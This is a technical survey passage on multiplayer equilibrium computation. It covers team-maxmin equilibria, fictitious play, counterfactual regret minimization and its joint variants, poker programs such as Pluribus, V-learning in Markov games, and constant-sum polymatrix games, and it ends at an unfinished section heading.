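In the last example, players 2 and 3 are a team with the same payoff, playing against a single adversary. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied zero-sum games of this kind in which teammates can agree on their strategies beforehand but must randomise independently. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the one in which the team's strategies guarantee it the highest payoff possible under this restriction. The team's payoff in this equilibrium is unique, and no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff (*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, 2023). If the teammates can coordinate fully, they are in effect one player in a two-player zero-sum game.

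In our example, the independent team can guarantee itself only 1/4, while a team with a shared coin can guarantee 1/2. Players 2 and 3 reached 1/2 without a coin because both chose their actions based on the round number.

The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that von Neumann's minimax theorem also fails for independent teams. In our example, the team can guarantee only 1/4, but no fixed strategy for player 1 can hold it below 1/2. Player 1 must choose one of the two numbers at least half the time, and the team can score that often by always choosing the other. With a shared signal, both values are 1/2.

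The same distinction arises in repeated games, where a player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on them as punishment. Player 1's threat point is 3/4 if the others must randomise independently and 1/2 if they can correlate. Having no regret guarantees player 1 only 1/2, because regret compares player 1's payoff with that of the best fixed action against the opponents' joint play, which can be correlated.

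Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measured what a team loses when its members don't correlate their actions. Their price of uncorrelation is the payoff the team can guarantee with a shared signal divided by the payoff it can guarantee without one. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they proved that with n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, this ratio is at most m^(n−2), and that some games reach this bound.

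The worst case generalises our example. Each of the n players, including the adversary, has m actions, and the team gets 1 if all players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With a shared signal, the teammates all choose the same random action and match the adversary with probability 1/m. Without a signal, each teammate randomises uniformly, and they all match the adversary with probability 1/m^(n−1). For five players with ten actions each, removing the signal lowers the team's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.0001. For three players with two actions each, it lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/4, and the game is our example with the adversary's two actions relabelled.

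The upper bound comes from turning a correlated plan into independent strategies. One teammate plays its marginal from the plan, and each of the others randomises uniformly over the actions it uses in the plan. A combination of actions with probability p in the plan still has probability at least p/m^(n−2), because the first teammate plays its part with probability at least p and each of the n − 2 others with probability at least 1/m.

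The product of a correlated plan's marginals can do much worse than the plan itself. Suppose an adversary chooses 0 or 1, and two teammates score only if both match that choice. A score is worth 1/9 on 0 and 1 on 1. With a shared signal, the teammates' best plan is to play (0,0) with probability 0.9 and (1,1) with probability 0.1.

| How the team plays | Payoff it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Shared signal | 0.1 |
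| Best independent strategies: each plays 0 with probability 3/4 | 0.0625 |
| One plays its marginal, the other randomises uniformly | 0.05 |
| Both play their marginals | 0.01 |

If both teammates play their marginals, they choose (1,1) only 1% of the time, so an adversary who always chooses 1 limits their expected payoff to 0.01. A team that has to give up its shared signal should therefore compute new strategies instead of using its marginals.

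In randomly generated games, correlation helped the team far less than in the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of player count, from three to five, and action count. In three-player games, the average price of uncorrelation settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. This slightly overstates the true price, because the solver sometimes found only a lower bound on what the team could guarantee without correlation. In Bertrand oligopoly games, however, where firms compete on price, correlation seemed to become more important with more actions.

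Computing the best independent strategies is also much harder than computing the best correlated plan. A linear program finds the correlated plan, although the number of combinations in the program grows exponentially with team size. Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard even for a fixed number of players, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### Fictitious play and its joint form

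In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the others' past action frequencies. With several opponents, the player can either record each opponent's frequencies separately and assume that the opponents act independently, or record how often each combination of their actions occurred.

In the betting game, suppose players 2 and 3 keep alternating together. Each opponent's action frequencies stay near one half, so a player who tracks them separately keeps betting on a mismatch and never wins. A player who tracks combinations sees that the opponents always match and bets on a match.

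Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, developed the version that uses combinations. It might seem to need far more memory. With nine opponents who have ten actions each, there are a billion combinations. However, the player never has to store them. It only needs the average payoff V_t(d) that each of its own actions d would have earned over the first t rounds, and it can update this after every round:

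V_t(d) = V_{t−1}(d) + [u_i(d, a_-i^t) − V_{t−1}(d)] / t.

The action with the highest average payoff against the opponents' past joint actions is the best response to their joint frequencies, because an action's expected payoff under those frequencies equals that average. A player with ten actions therefore stores ten averages, however many opponents it has. Marden and colleagues added inertia, meaning that a player sometimes repeats its last action, and proved that play then converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in a broad class of potential games.

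The joint form is also closer to no-regret learning. An action's regret is its average payoff V_t(d) minus the average payoff the player actually received, so the action with the highest average payoff also has the highest regret. With several opponents, regret matching plays near-best responses to their joint past play, so it approximately follows the joint form. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* leaves open whether this makes the long-run behaviour of the two processes the same with three or more players. One obstacle is that the average of two product distributions need not be a product distribution.

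Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm in either form, because it is deterministic. The same paper gives a two-player example, where the two forms coincide:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

If the players start with different actions, they always switch at the same time, so their actions never match and they get 0 in every round. Their frequencies nevertheless approach the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each would average √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59. The marginal gap goes to zero while the regret stays at about 0.59 or more. So even when fictitious play converges, the players may not earn the equilibrium's payoffs.

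### Rationalizability with independent and correlated beliefs

A similar choice arises when players reason about each other without any history. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced rationalizability in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that opponents play only rationalizable actions. The original version assumed that players believe their opponents choose independently. Correlated rationalizability also allows beliefs that opponents' actions are correlated.

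Independent and correlated rationalizability are the same with two players. With three or more, correlated rationalizability can allow more actions. The actions it allows are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions, because an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any joint distribution of the opponents' actions.

We can see the difference by giving player 1 two more bets in the betting game. One pays 1 if both opponents choose 0, and the other pays 1 if both choose 1. If player 1 believes that the opponents always match, choosing 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the expected payoff is 0.6 for betting on a match, 0.5 for each new bet, and 0 for betting on a mismatch, so betting on a match is the best response.

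Betting on a match is not a best response to any independent belief. It is at least as good as betting on a mismatch only if the probability of a match is at least 0.625. It is at least as good as the new bets only if each number accounts for at least 40% of the matches, so (0,0) and (1,1) must each have probability at least 0.25. If the opponents independently choose 0 with probabilities p and q, then pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) must both be at least 1/4. Their product, p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), is then at least 1/16, which is possible only if p = q = 1/2. But then the opponents match only half the time, which is less than 0.625.

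Deleting actions that are never a best response to independent opponents would therefore remove the bet on a match. But when the opponents always match, choosing each number half the time, betting on a match is the only fixed bet that leaves player 1 without regret. Deleting only strictly dominated actions is safer for games that no-regret learners play.

### How far average strategies are from equilibrium

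These examples don't show how often such failures occur. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Ganzfried, 2020) measures the marginal gap in random games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It compares fictitious play with separate frequencies to counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which is the same as regret matching in games where each player moves once. The table shows the largest marginal gap of any player, averaged over at least 10,000 games with ten actions per player. Both algorithms ran for 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in games with five players.

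| Players | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.043 |

The identity lets us estimate how much of this error comes from correlation. Regret matching's average regret with k actions is at most √(k/T), which is 0.032 here. With three players, CFR's average gap was 0.060, so at least 0.028 of it must come from C_i and D_i. The true amount is probably much larger, because CFR's regrets seem to have been far below the bound. In two-player zero-sum games, the sum of the gaps equals the sum of the regrets, and the larger gap averaged only 0.003. The study did not measure C_i and D_i separately.

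Tests on random payoffs may overstate the typical gap. Ganzfried also tested both algorithms on nine classes of five-player games from GAMUT, a standard generator of test games, after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In seven of the classes, including congestion and polymatrix games, both algorithms had average gaps below 0.001. The largest average gap was about 0.025, in the covariant games.

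Ganzfried (2022), in *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization*, reduced these errors by running fictitious play from five starting points and keeping the result with the smallest marginal gap. For three players with ten actions, this cut the average gap from 0.056 to 0.015, so much of the error in the 2020 figures depended on where play started.

In 2010, Abou Risk and Szafron reported a gap of 0.130 for CFR after 100 million iterations in three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. This led researchers to believe that CFR does not come close to an equilibrium in this game. MacQueen and Wright repeated the test from 30 random starting points, and the gap was at most 0.017 in every run after 10,000 iterations. For a variant called CFR+, it was at most 0.013 after 1,000 iterations.

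Running CFR for more iterations can make its average strategies worse. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card and there is a single round of betting. With a five-card deck, CFR's average strategies improved for several hundred iterations and then became significantly worse. Because poker is constant-sum, the players' marginal gaps sum to their regrets plus their deviation corrections. CFR's bound on regret keeps shrinking, so the later worsening probably comes from growing correlation between opponents. With six cards, both CFR and fictitious play had lower gaps than the paper's new algorithm throughout the run, and fictitious play again did better than CFR.

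The new algorithm avoids averaging. It follows an idea from *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which reported that its method beat fictitious play and regret matching on several types of GAMUT games. At each step, the algorithm computes every player's best response to the current strategies, then adjusts all the strategies to reduce the sum of the marginal gaps. It returns the players' final strategies, which they play independently, so there is no correlation to lose. On its own, it reached a largest gap of 0.0016 with five cards. When it started from the best result of 1,000 iterations of fictitious play, the gap fell well below 0.0001. So for finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with several players, the average strategies may be more useful as a starting point than as the final answer.

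## Sequential games: what the stored average leaves out

The games so far had a single simultaneous move, so a program could in principle store the joint average as a table. In a game with several moves, such as poker, an "action" in the definition of regret becomes a complete plan for the game, and a table of joint plans is far too large to store. Most programs therefore keep one average strategy per player, even in games where the theoretical guarantees hold only for the joint average.

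### Information sets and plans

An extensive-form game is a tree. At each node, either a player or chance moves (chance might deal a card, for example), and each leaf gives the players' payoffs. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as all the deals that differ only in the opponent's cards. Under perfect recall, players never forget what they have seen or done.

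In two-player Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. Player 1 checks or bets one chip, and after a check, player 2 may bet. A player who faces a bet folds or calls. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins. For each card it might hold, player 1 has an opening decision and a response to a bet, which makes six information sets with two actions each. A plan names an action at every information set, so player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 plans.

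A behavioural strategy instead gives action probabilities at each information set, which takes only six numbers here. If we treat the plans as the actions of one large simultaneous game, the definitions of regret and coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) still apply, but the table becomes enormous. The smallest game that Celli and colleagues tested, three-player Kuhn poker with six cards, has 72 information sets with two actions each, so there are 2⁷² combinations of plans, or about 5 × 10²¹.

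### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids the table by handling regret separately at each information set. In every round, it does the following for each player and information set:

1. Compute the information set's counterfactual value, which is the player's expected payoff from there on, multiplied by the probability that chance and the other players lead there. The player's own probability of getting there is left out.
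2. For each action, compute what this value would be if the player always took that action there. Add the difference to the action's running total of regret.
3. In the next round, choose the action probabilities there by regret matching, in proportion to the positive totals.

Suppose all strategies start uniform, and player 2 holds the Jack and faces a bet. The probability that player 2 is dealt the Jack and player 1 bets is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Folding loses 1 chip and calling loses 2, since the Jack never wins, so the counterfactual values are −1/6 for folding, −1/3 for calling and −1/4 for the uniform mixture. Folding therefore has a regret of 1/12 and calling −1/12, and from the second round on player 2 always folds the Jack.

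Low regret at every information set implies low regret for the whole game. Gibson shows that a player's average regret after T rounds is at most the product of its payoff range, its number of information sets, and √(A/T), where A is the largest number of actions at any of those sets. In Kuhn poker, the range is 4 and each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound is about 34/√T, which falls to 0.01 after about 11.5 million rounds.

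### What the average strategy represents

CFR also stores an average strategy. At each information set, it averages the player's action probabilities over the rounds, weighting each round by the probability that the player's own actions in that round would lead there. This gives little weight to rounds in which the player's strategy would rarely lead to that information set.

Suppose player 1 first chooses Stop or Continue, and after Continue chooses L or R. In round 1 it continues with probability 1 and then plays L. In round 2 it continues with probability 0.2 and then plays R. Weighting each round by the probability of continuing gives L an average probability of 1/1.2 = 5/6 after Continue, while an unweighted average gives it 1/2.

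| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 2 | Mean over rounds | Weighted average | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Continue, L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Continue, R | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weighted average reproduces player 1's mixture over the rounds exactly. In any game with perfect recall, the average strategy reaches each leaf with the same probability as the mixture does, against any fixed strategies of the other players.

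The stored averages do not preserve the correlation between the players' choices, however. Suppose player 2 also chooses L or R, without seeing player 1's choice, and plays L in round 1 and R in round 2. In the actual rounds, the players match whenever player 1 continues, so the probability that player 1 continues and they match is 0.6 on average. If both use their stored averages, player 2 plays L half the time regardless of what player 1 does, and that probability falls to 0.3.

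The average strategies are a compact form of the marginals from the earlier sections, and the payoff and deviation corrections apply to them with plans in place of actions. In two-player zero-sum games the payoff corrections cancel, so CFR can safely discard the joint play.

### Keeping the joint play: CFR-S and CFR-Jr

Celli and colleagues proposed two changes to CFR that recover a CCE in any extensive-form game with perfect recall. The simpler one, CFR-S, samples a complete plan for each player in each round by drawing an action at every information set from that player's current strategy. Each player updates its regrets against the plans sampled for the others, and the program stores the combination of plans. The frequencies of these combinations converge to the set of CCEs with probability 1, but sampling noise slows convergence.

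CFR-Jr avoids sampling. In each round of ordinary CFR, it converts each player's behavioural strategy into a probability distribution over plans, multiplies the players' distributions together, and adds the product to a running average. If every player's average regret is at most ε, this average is an ε-CCE.

The difficulty is the conversion. Choosing independently at each information set would give positive probability to exponentially many plans. But many distributions over plans lead to the same outcomes, and CFR-Jr constructs a small one:

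1. For each leaf, record the probability that the player's own actions would allow play to reach it.
2. Among all plans, find the one for which the smallest number recorded at any leaf it can reach is largest.
3. Give the plan that smallest number as its probability, and subtract it from every leaf the plan can reach.
4. Repeat until all the recorded numbers are zero.

For example, suppose a player gets a high or a low card, bets the high card with probability 0.7 and the low card with probability 0.4, and the game then ends. The algorithm first gives probability 0.6 to the plan "bet high, check low". This leaves 0.1 for betting high, 0.3 for checking high and 0.4 for betting low. It then gives 0.3 to "check high, bet low" and the last 0.1 to "bet both". Choosing independently for each card would use all four plans. The three-plan version correlates the player's actions for the two cards,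 but the player holds only one of them in any hand, so the outcome probabilities are the same.

Each repetition reduces at least one leaf to zero, so the number of plans is at most the number of leaves, |Z|, and the running time is of order |Z|². With 20 possible cards instead of two, this method needs at most 40 plans, while independent choices would need about a million.

Celli and colleagues measured how long both algorithms took to come within a given distance of a CCE, as a fraction of the payoff range:

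| Game | Information sets | CFR-S to 0.05 | CFR-Jr to 0.05 | CFR-S to 0.005 | CFR-Jr to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 players, 6 cards | 72 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 9 h 15 min | 13 s |
| Kuhn poker, 3 players, 10 cards | 120 | 23 s | 7 s | over 24 h | 73 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 players, 4 ranks | 1,200 | 11 min | 75 s | over 24 h | 6 h |
| Goofspiel, 2 players | 4,856 | 2 min | 1 min 36 s | 3 h 28 min | 56 min |
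| Goofspiel, 3 players | 98,508 | 33 min | 1 h 21 min | 15 h 32 min | 5 h |

An earlier exact method took almost four hours on the first game and over 24 hours on the other four. CFR-Jr was usually much faster than CFR-S, but in four of the eight versions of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, only CFR-S came within 0.0005 in 24 hours.

They also ran plain CFR on a two-player version of Goofspiel whose tie-breaking rule makes it general-sum. The product of CFR's average strategies was much further from a CCE than the output of either new algorithm, and it gave the players a lower total payoff. This is stronger evidence against the stored average than the small matrix games provide, because this version of Goofspiel has thousands of information sets and CFR is a standard algorithm.

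Celli and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a CCE whose total payoff is within any polynomial factor of the best. This holds for two-player games with chance moves and for three-player games. In practice, CFR-Jr reached at least 89% of the best total in all but one of the general-sum games. In the three-player Goofspiel game in the table, it reached 73%.

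### Poker programs that used the average anyway

Poker players at a table have no shared signal, and a program's opponents have not trained with it. Gibson remarks that it is unclear how a practitioner should use a correlated equilibrium here. Developers of three-player poker programs therefore used CFR's average strategies without a guarantee, and the programs did well.

Three-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets, so developers ran CFR on a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. In 2009, a simple strategy of this kind won the Annual Computer Poker Competition's three-player instant-runoff event, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest program. The 2010 and 2011 winners added finer strategies for common situations in which one player had folded. Gibson's program won both three-player events in 2012. It distinguished many more hands in the situations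 that came up most often or had the most chips at stake. All of these winners played average strategies.

Gibson offered a partial explanation. He called an action at an information set strictly dominated if, from there on, some other strategy does better against every opponent strategy that can reach that set. In Kuhn poker, calling with the Jack and folding the King are both strictly dominated. Once player 2 avoids both, player 1 should not bet the Queen either, because player 2 will fold a Jack and will call and win with a King. Betting the Queen then averages −1/2 chip, while checking and then calling a bet two thirds of the time averages at least −1/3.

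Gibson proved that CFR eliminates dominated actions, including those that become dominated only after others are removed. A dominated action loses a fixed amount against some alternative whenever opponents reach the information set, while the player's largest total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The dominated action's total regret therefore eventually becomes and stays negative, and regret matching stops playing it. The proof assumes that opponents keep reaching the information set often enough and that rounds in which no action there has positive regret become rare. Gibson could not prove the second assumption, but his measurements in three-player Hold'em supported it.

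Under these assumptions, dominated actions also disappear from the average strategy. The average can still be a dominated mixture, as in his example, which mixed two actions that were each sensible in some rounds.

A strategy can do well in a small game just by avoiding dominated actions. In a mock Kuhn poker tournament, Gibson entered a strategy that avoided iteratively dominated actions and otherwise played at random. It broke even against three Nash equilibrium strategies and won the most overall, 43 thousandths of a chip per hand compared with 33 to 36 for the equilibrium strategies. In Texas Hold'em, however, few dominated actions are easy to identify, and Gibson left open how much of CFR's success comes from avoiding them.

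### The current strategy instead of the average

Because the average has no guarantee in games with more than two players, Gibson proposed discarding it and playing the strategy from the latest round, which CFR computes anyway. This halves the memory required. It also avoids the loss of correlation, since the players' strategies within a single round are independent. But regret bounds concern averages over many rounds, so they do not guarantee that the latest strategy performs well.

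Gibson compared the average strategy with the current strategy in a reduced version of three-player Hold'em with 262 million information sets. The average needed about ten times as many rounds to reach the same level of play. Without the average, a version twice as large fit in the same memory, and the current strategy trained on it eventually beat both strategies from the smaller version. Gibson also reran the training for his 2012 program. The average took 20 days to win 25 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against earlier champions, while the current strategy did better after five days. But in a two-player zero-sum game, only the average approached equilibrium, as the theory predicts.

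Pluribus was the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Hold'em. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained its "blueprint" strategy by self-play with a sampling version of CFR. They stored the average strategy for the first betting round. For later rounds, they saved the current strategy to disk every 200 minutes and averaged these snapshots, which cut memory use by nearly half. They note that the average has no theoretical advantage over the current strategy in six-player poker.

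After the first betting round, Pluribus searched for a better strategy during play by running CFR on the rest of the hand. It then played the strategy from the last iteration, because the average strategy still included poor actions from early iterations. It used the average strategy to estimate which cards each player might hold.

Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. In another experiment, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm did not aim for an equilibrium, partly because when players compute different Nash equilibria, their combined strategies need not form one. The results show that Pluribus was strong, but they do not isolate the effect of averaging, because Pluribus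 also differed from earlier programs in its search and its treatment of similar hands.

Since then, researchers have tested the average strategies more carefully, including in three-player Leduc poker, where the marginal gaps were smaller than earlier work suggested. The joint average also has a stronger guarantee now: the frequencies from CFR-S converge to the set of extensive-form coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player cannot gain even by abandoning the recommendations partway through the game, before seeing the next one.

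### Markov games and the hidden episode number

In a Markov game, players move simultaneously at each of H steps. The current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov policy chooses an action using only the current state and step, while a general policy can also use the history of the episode. If we treat whole policies as actions, a mixture over T training episodes is a CCE when no player has regret against any general policy.

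Such a mixture is usually not a Markov policy. Suppose a game has two steps and one state, and both players play a at both steps in episode 1 and b at both steps in episode 2. If we draw one of the episodes at random, the second step always repeats the first. A Markov policy that draws (a,a) or (b,b) with equal probability, independently at each step, gives each joint action the same probability at each step as the mixture does, but its second step differs from its first half the time.

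This persistence lets a player infer the hidden episode number. Suppose player 2 plays a at all ten steps in half the episodes and b at all ten in the other half, and player 1 gets 1 for each match. Player 2's payoff is constant, so player 2 never has regret. Player 1 averages 5 by guessing at random, and no fixed Markov policy does better. But after seeing the result of the first step, player 1 knows what player 2 will do for the rest of the episode, and copying that action earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 on average. The mixture is therefore stable against Markov deviations but far from a CCE. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* points out that the best response to a sequence of Markov policies is in general not Markov.

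### V-learning

V-learning, developed into a general method in *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), solves this problem by redrawing the episode number at every step. During training, each player runs a separate bandit algorithm (one that receives only the payoff of the action it took) for every state and step. Each algorithm treats the immediate payoff plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff of its action. Training needs no communication or shared randomness.

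After K training episodes, the players execute the output policy as follows:

1. Draw an episode number k at random from 1 to K.
2. At the current state and step, list the earlier visits to that state at that step, before episode k. Draw one of them, with a higher probability for more recent visits.
3. Play the strategy that the bandit algorithm used on that visit, set k to that visit's episode, and repeat from step 2 for the next state.

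The probabilities in step 2 come from the learning rate, which is (H+1)/(H+t) on the t-th visit. With H = 2 and three earlier visits, they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each bandit algorithm keeps its regret low under these weights after any number of visits. So even a player who works out the current k learns only which mixture of earlier strategies comes next, and no fixed action gains much against that mixture.

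The players need to share a random seed at the start so that they all draw the same visits. After that they need no communication, because they all see the same states. Jin and colleagues proved that the result is an ε-CCE after on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions of any player. Earlier methods scaled with the number of action combinations, which is 10 billion for ten players with ten actions each. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can use separate seeds and still get an approximate Nash equilibrium.

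The output policy depends on the states visited earlier in the episode as well as on the seed, so it is not a Markov policy. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) makes the same point about V-learning's policies in general. Storing the output policy takes on the order of HSK times the sum of the players' action counts. With H = 10 steps, S = 100 states, K = 10⁶ episodes and ten players with ten actions each, that is about 10¹¹ numbers, compared with 10¹³ for the full table of joint probabilities. For two players, the full table is smaller, at 10⁵ numbers compared with about 2 × 10¹⁰ for the output policy.

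*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2021)* simplifies the weights by updating in stages, but its output policy also starts with a randomly drawn episode. The faster algorithm in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* also uses the redrawing, and its CCE gap shrinks like log T / T, improving on the previous best rate of log⁵ T / T. The new bound grows with the number of actions A like (log A)², while the best bound for correlated equilibria grows like A^2.5. For 100 actions, these factors are about 21 and 100,000. The algorithm assumes that players can look up expected payoffs and transition probabilities, so its rates are not directly comparable with V-learning's episode counts.

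### Players who see their whole policy in advance

The definition of correlated equilibrium in a Markov game depends on when players see their recommendations. In the strictest version, the normal-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player its complete policy before play, and the player may use all of it to decide whether to deviate. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this version is harder to satisfy.

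In their example, player 1 either stops and gets 5/4 or enters a game where both players want to match. Matching on B gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, matching on S reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch gives both players 0. If the mediator recommends B or S to both players with equal probability, entering is worth 3/2 on average, so player 1 should enter if they will see the recommendation only afterward. But if player 1 already knows that the recommendation is S, entering is worth only 1, so they should stop.

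Their solution is to require that following the recommendation has the same expected payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. Always recommending B satisfies this, and so does any Nash equilibrium. The algorithm tries a grid of possible constant payoffs for each state and solves a linear program for each payoff, working backwards from the last step. When recommendations are independent across states, seeing the rest of its policy tells a player nothing useful about its future payoff.

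The running time is S(AH/ε) raised to a power proportional to the number of players, times a polynomial in the input size. This is efficient for a fixed number of players, but the algorithm is centralised and must know the game, so it does not show that independent learners reach such equilibria. If recommendations must be independent across states, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, either with many players or with three players and exponentially small ε. It is not known whether a comparable algorithm exists for extensive-form games with hidden information, even for two players.

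### Mixtures of a few product policies

A T-round run of independent learners produces a uniform mixture of T product policies. Researchers call a CCE of this form T-sparse, and a 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium. If finding a T-sparse CCE is hard, efficient learners cannot reach low regret within T rounds. In simultaneous-move games, multiplicative weights finds one easily. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound from the first section gives a 0.1-CCE after 921 rounds.

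*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* proves that in two-player Markov games, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sequence of product Markov policies with low regret for both players, unless Nash equilibria are also easy to compute. A similar result holds for general policies in three-player games. If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in the number of players. All three results hold even if one central program controls all the players.

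The proof turns a sparse CCE into a Nash equilibrium. It has players repeat a simultaneous-move game many times within one episode. A deviating player does not know which of the T product policies the others are using, but can learn it from their actions and then best-respond. For example, if one policy plays a with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, then after 60 a's and 40 b's the first is about 3,300 times (1.5²⁰) as likely to have produced them. Since no deviation from a CCE gains much, the players' strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium in some repetition, and a program can search the T policies to find it. If general policies are allowed, two players could deter deviations by threatening punishment, so that version of the proof adds a third player.

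V-learning does not contradict this, because it redraws the episode at each of the H steps. This allows up to K^H sequences of episodes, so its output mixes far more than K product policies. But it plays a product Markov policy in each training episode, and the theorem implies that these policies do not in general have low regret. So drawing one training episode and keeping it for all H steps, as one would in a simultaneous-move game, need not give a CCE.

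Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, extended the argument to extensive-form games with three or more players. Under a stronger but standard assumption about the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria, efficient algorithms need more rounds than any fixed power of log |T| to reach even a constant level of regret, where |T| is the number of nodes in the game tree. The bound is consistent with algorithms such as CFR, whose number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the tree. It is unknown whether the bound holds for two players.

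They point out that if each round's strategy is a large neural network, storing a CCE can mean storing a long sequence of networks. A CCE that mixed only two product policies would avoid most of that storage, but their result implies that no efficient algorithm can find one in every three-player extensive-form game.

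## Games in which the marginals are enough

In two-player zero-sum games, the marginals are enough as long as the regrets are small. The same holds for any number of players if all payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players and always add up to the same total. Marginals take less memory than a joint policy and need no shared signal.

### Constant-sum polymatrix games

In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays its own two-player game. Every player chooses one action, uses it in all of its pairwise games at once, and receives the sum of the payoffs:

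u_i(a) = Σ_{j≠i} u_ij(a_i, a_j).

For ten players with ten actions each, a full payoff table has 100 billion entries, while the pairwise tables have 9,000 in total.

A polymatrix game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total for every combination of actions. The pairwise games need not be constant-sum. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in her own area. An evader gets 1 if nobody checks the exit, and otherwise the inspector who checks it gets 1. The total always equals the number of evaders, but the payoffs between one evader and one inspector add up to 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's area and to 0 otherwise.

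We can rewrite this game so that every pair is constant-sum by giving each evader a fixed payoff of 1 and transferring 1 from the evader to an inspector who catches them. Cai and colleagues proved that every constant-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten with constant-sum pairs. They also gave an efficient test for whether a polymatrix game is constant-sum, which avoids checking every combination of actions.

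### From a CCE to a Nash equilibrium

In a constant-sum polymatrix game with n players, the marginals of any ε-CCE form an nε-Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the earlier identity with the payoff correction C_i and the deviation correction D_i:

marginal gap_i = external regret_i + C_i + D_i.

1. Each D_i is zero. If player i commits to an action d, its expected payoff is the sum over opponents j of the expected value of u_ij(d, a_j). Each term depends only on how often opponent j plays each action, so correlation between opponents makes no difference.
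2. The C_i add up to zero, as in any constant-sum game.
3. Adding the identities for all players therefore shows that the marginal gaps sum to the regrets, which are at most nε in total.
4. No marginal gap is negative, so each is at most nε.

Cai and colleagues proved the exact case (ε = 0) using a linear program that minimises the sum of the players' best-response values. Cai and Daskalakis had already shown, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, that the average strategies of no-regret learners converge to Nash equilibria in these games. The version with ε comes from MacQueen and Wright.

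The factor n is necessary. Suppose player 1 plays matching pennies against players 2 and 3, winning 1 from each opponent it matches and losing 1 to each opponent it does not. Player 1 plays action a with probability 0.5, and each opponent plays a with probability 0.575. Correlation raises the probability of matching each opponent from 0.5 to 0.55, so player 1 averages 0.2 in total. Always playing a would average 0.3. Each opponent averages −0.1 and could break even with a fixed action, so all three regrets are 0.1. If everyone plays their marginals independently, player 1 averages 0 and can gain 0.3 by always playing a, which is three times the regret.

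Games with more players therefore need more training. For the marginals of ten players to be within 0.01 of a Nash equilibrium, each player's regret must be at most 0.001. That is a fifth of what suffices for two players, so the multiplicative weights bound requires 25 times as many rounds.

Each C_i is at least −ε and the C_i sum to zero, so each player's payoff under the joint policy is at most ε below and at most (n − 1)ε above its payoff under the marginals.

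The joint play itself can still be correlated. Cai and colleagues describe three players in a circle, where each wins 1 from the next player if they match and pays 1 otherwise. If all three alternate together between heads and tails, everyone gets 0 in every round and no fixed action does better. The uniform marginals are a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. (MacQueen and Wright describe the CCEs of these games as product distributions. This example is not one, but their proof needs only the marginals.)

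### Both conditions matter

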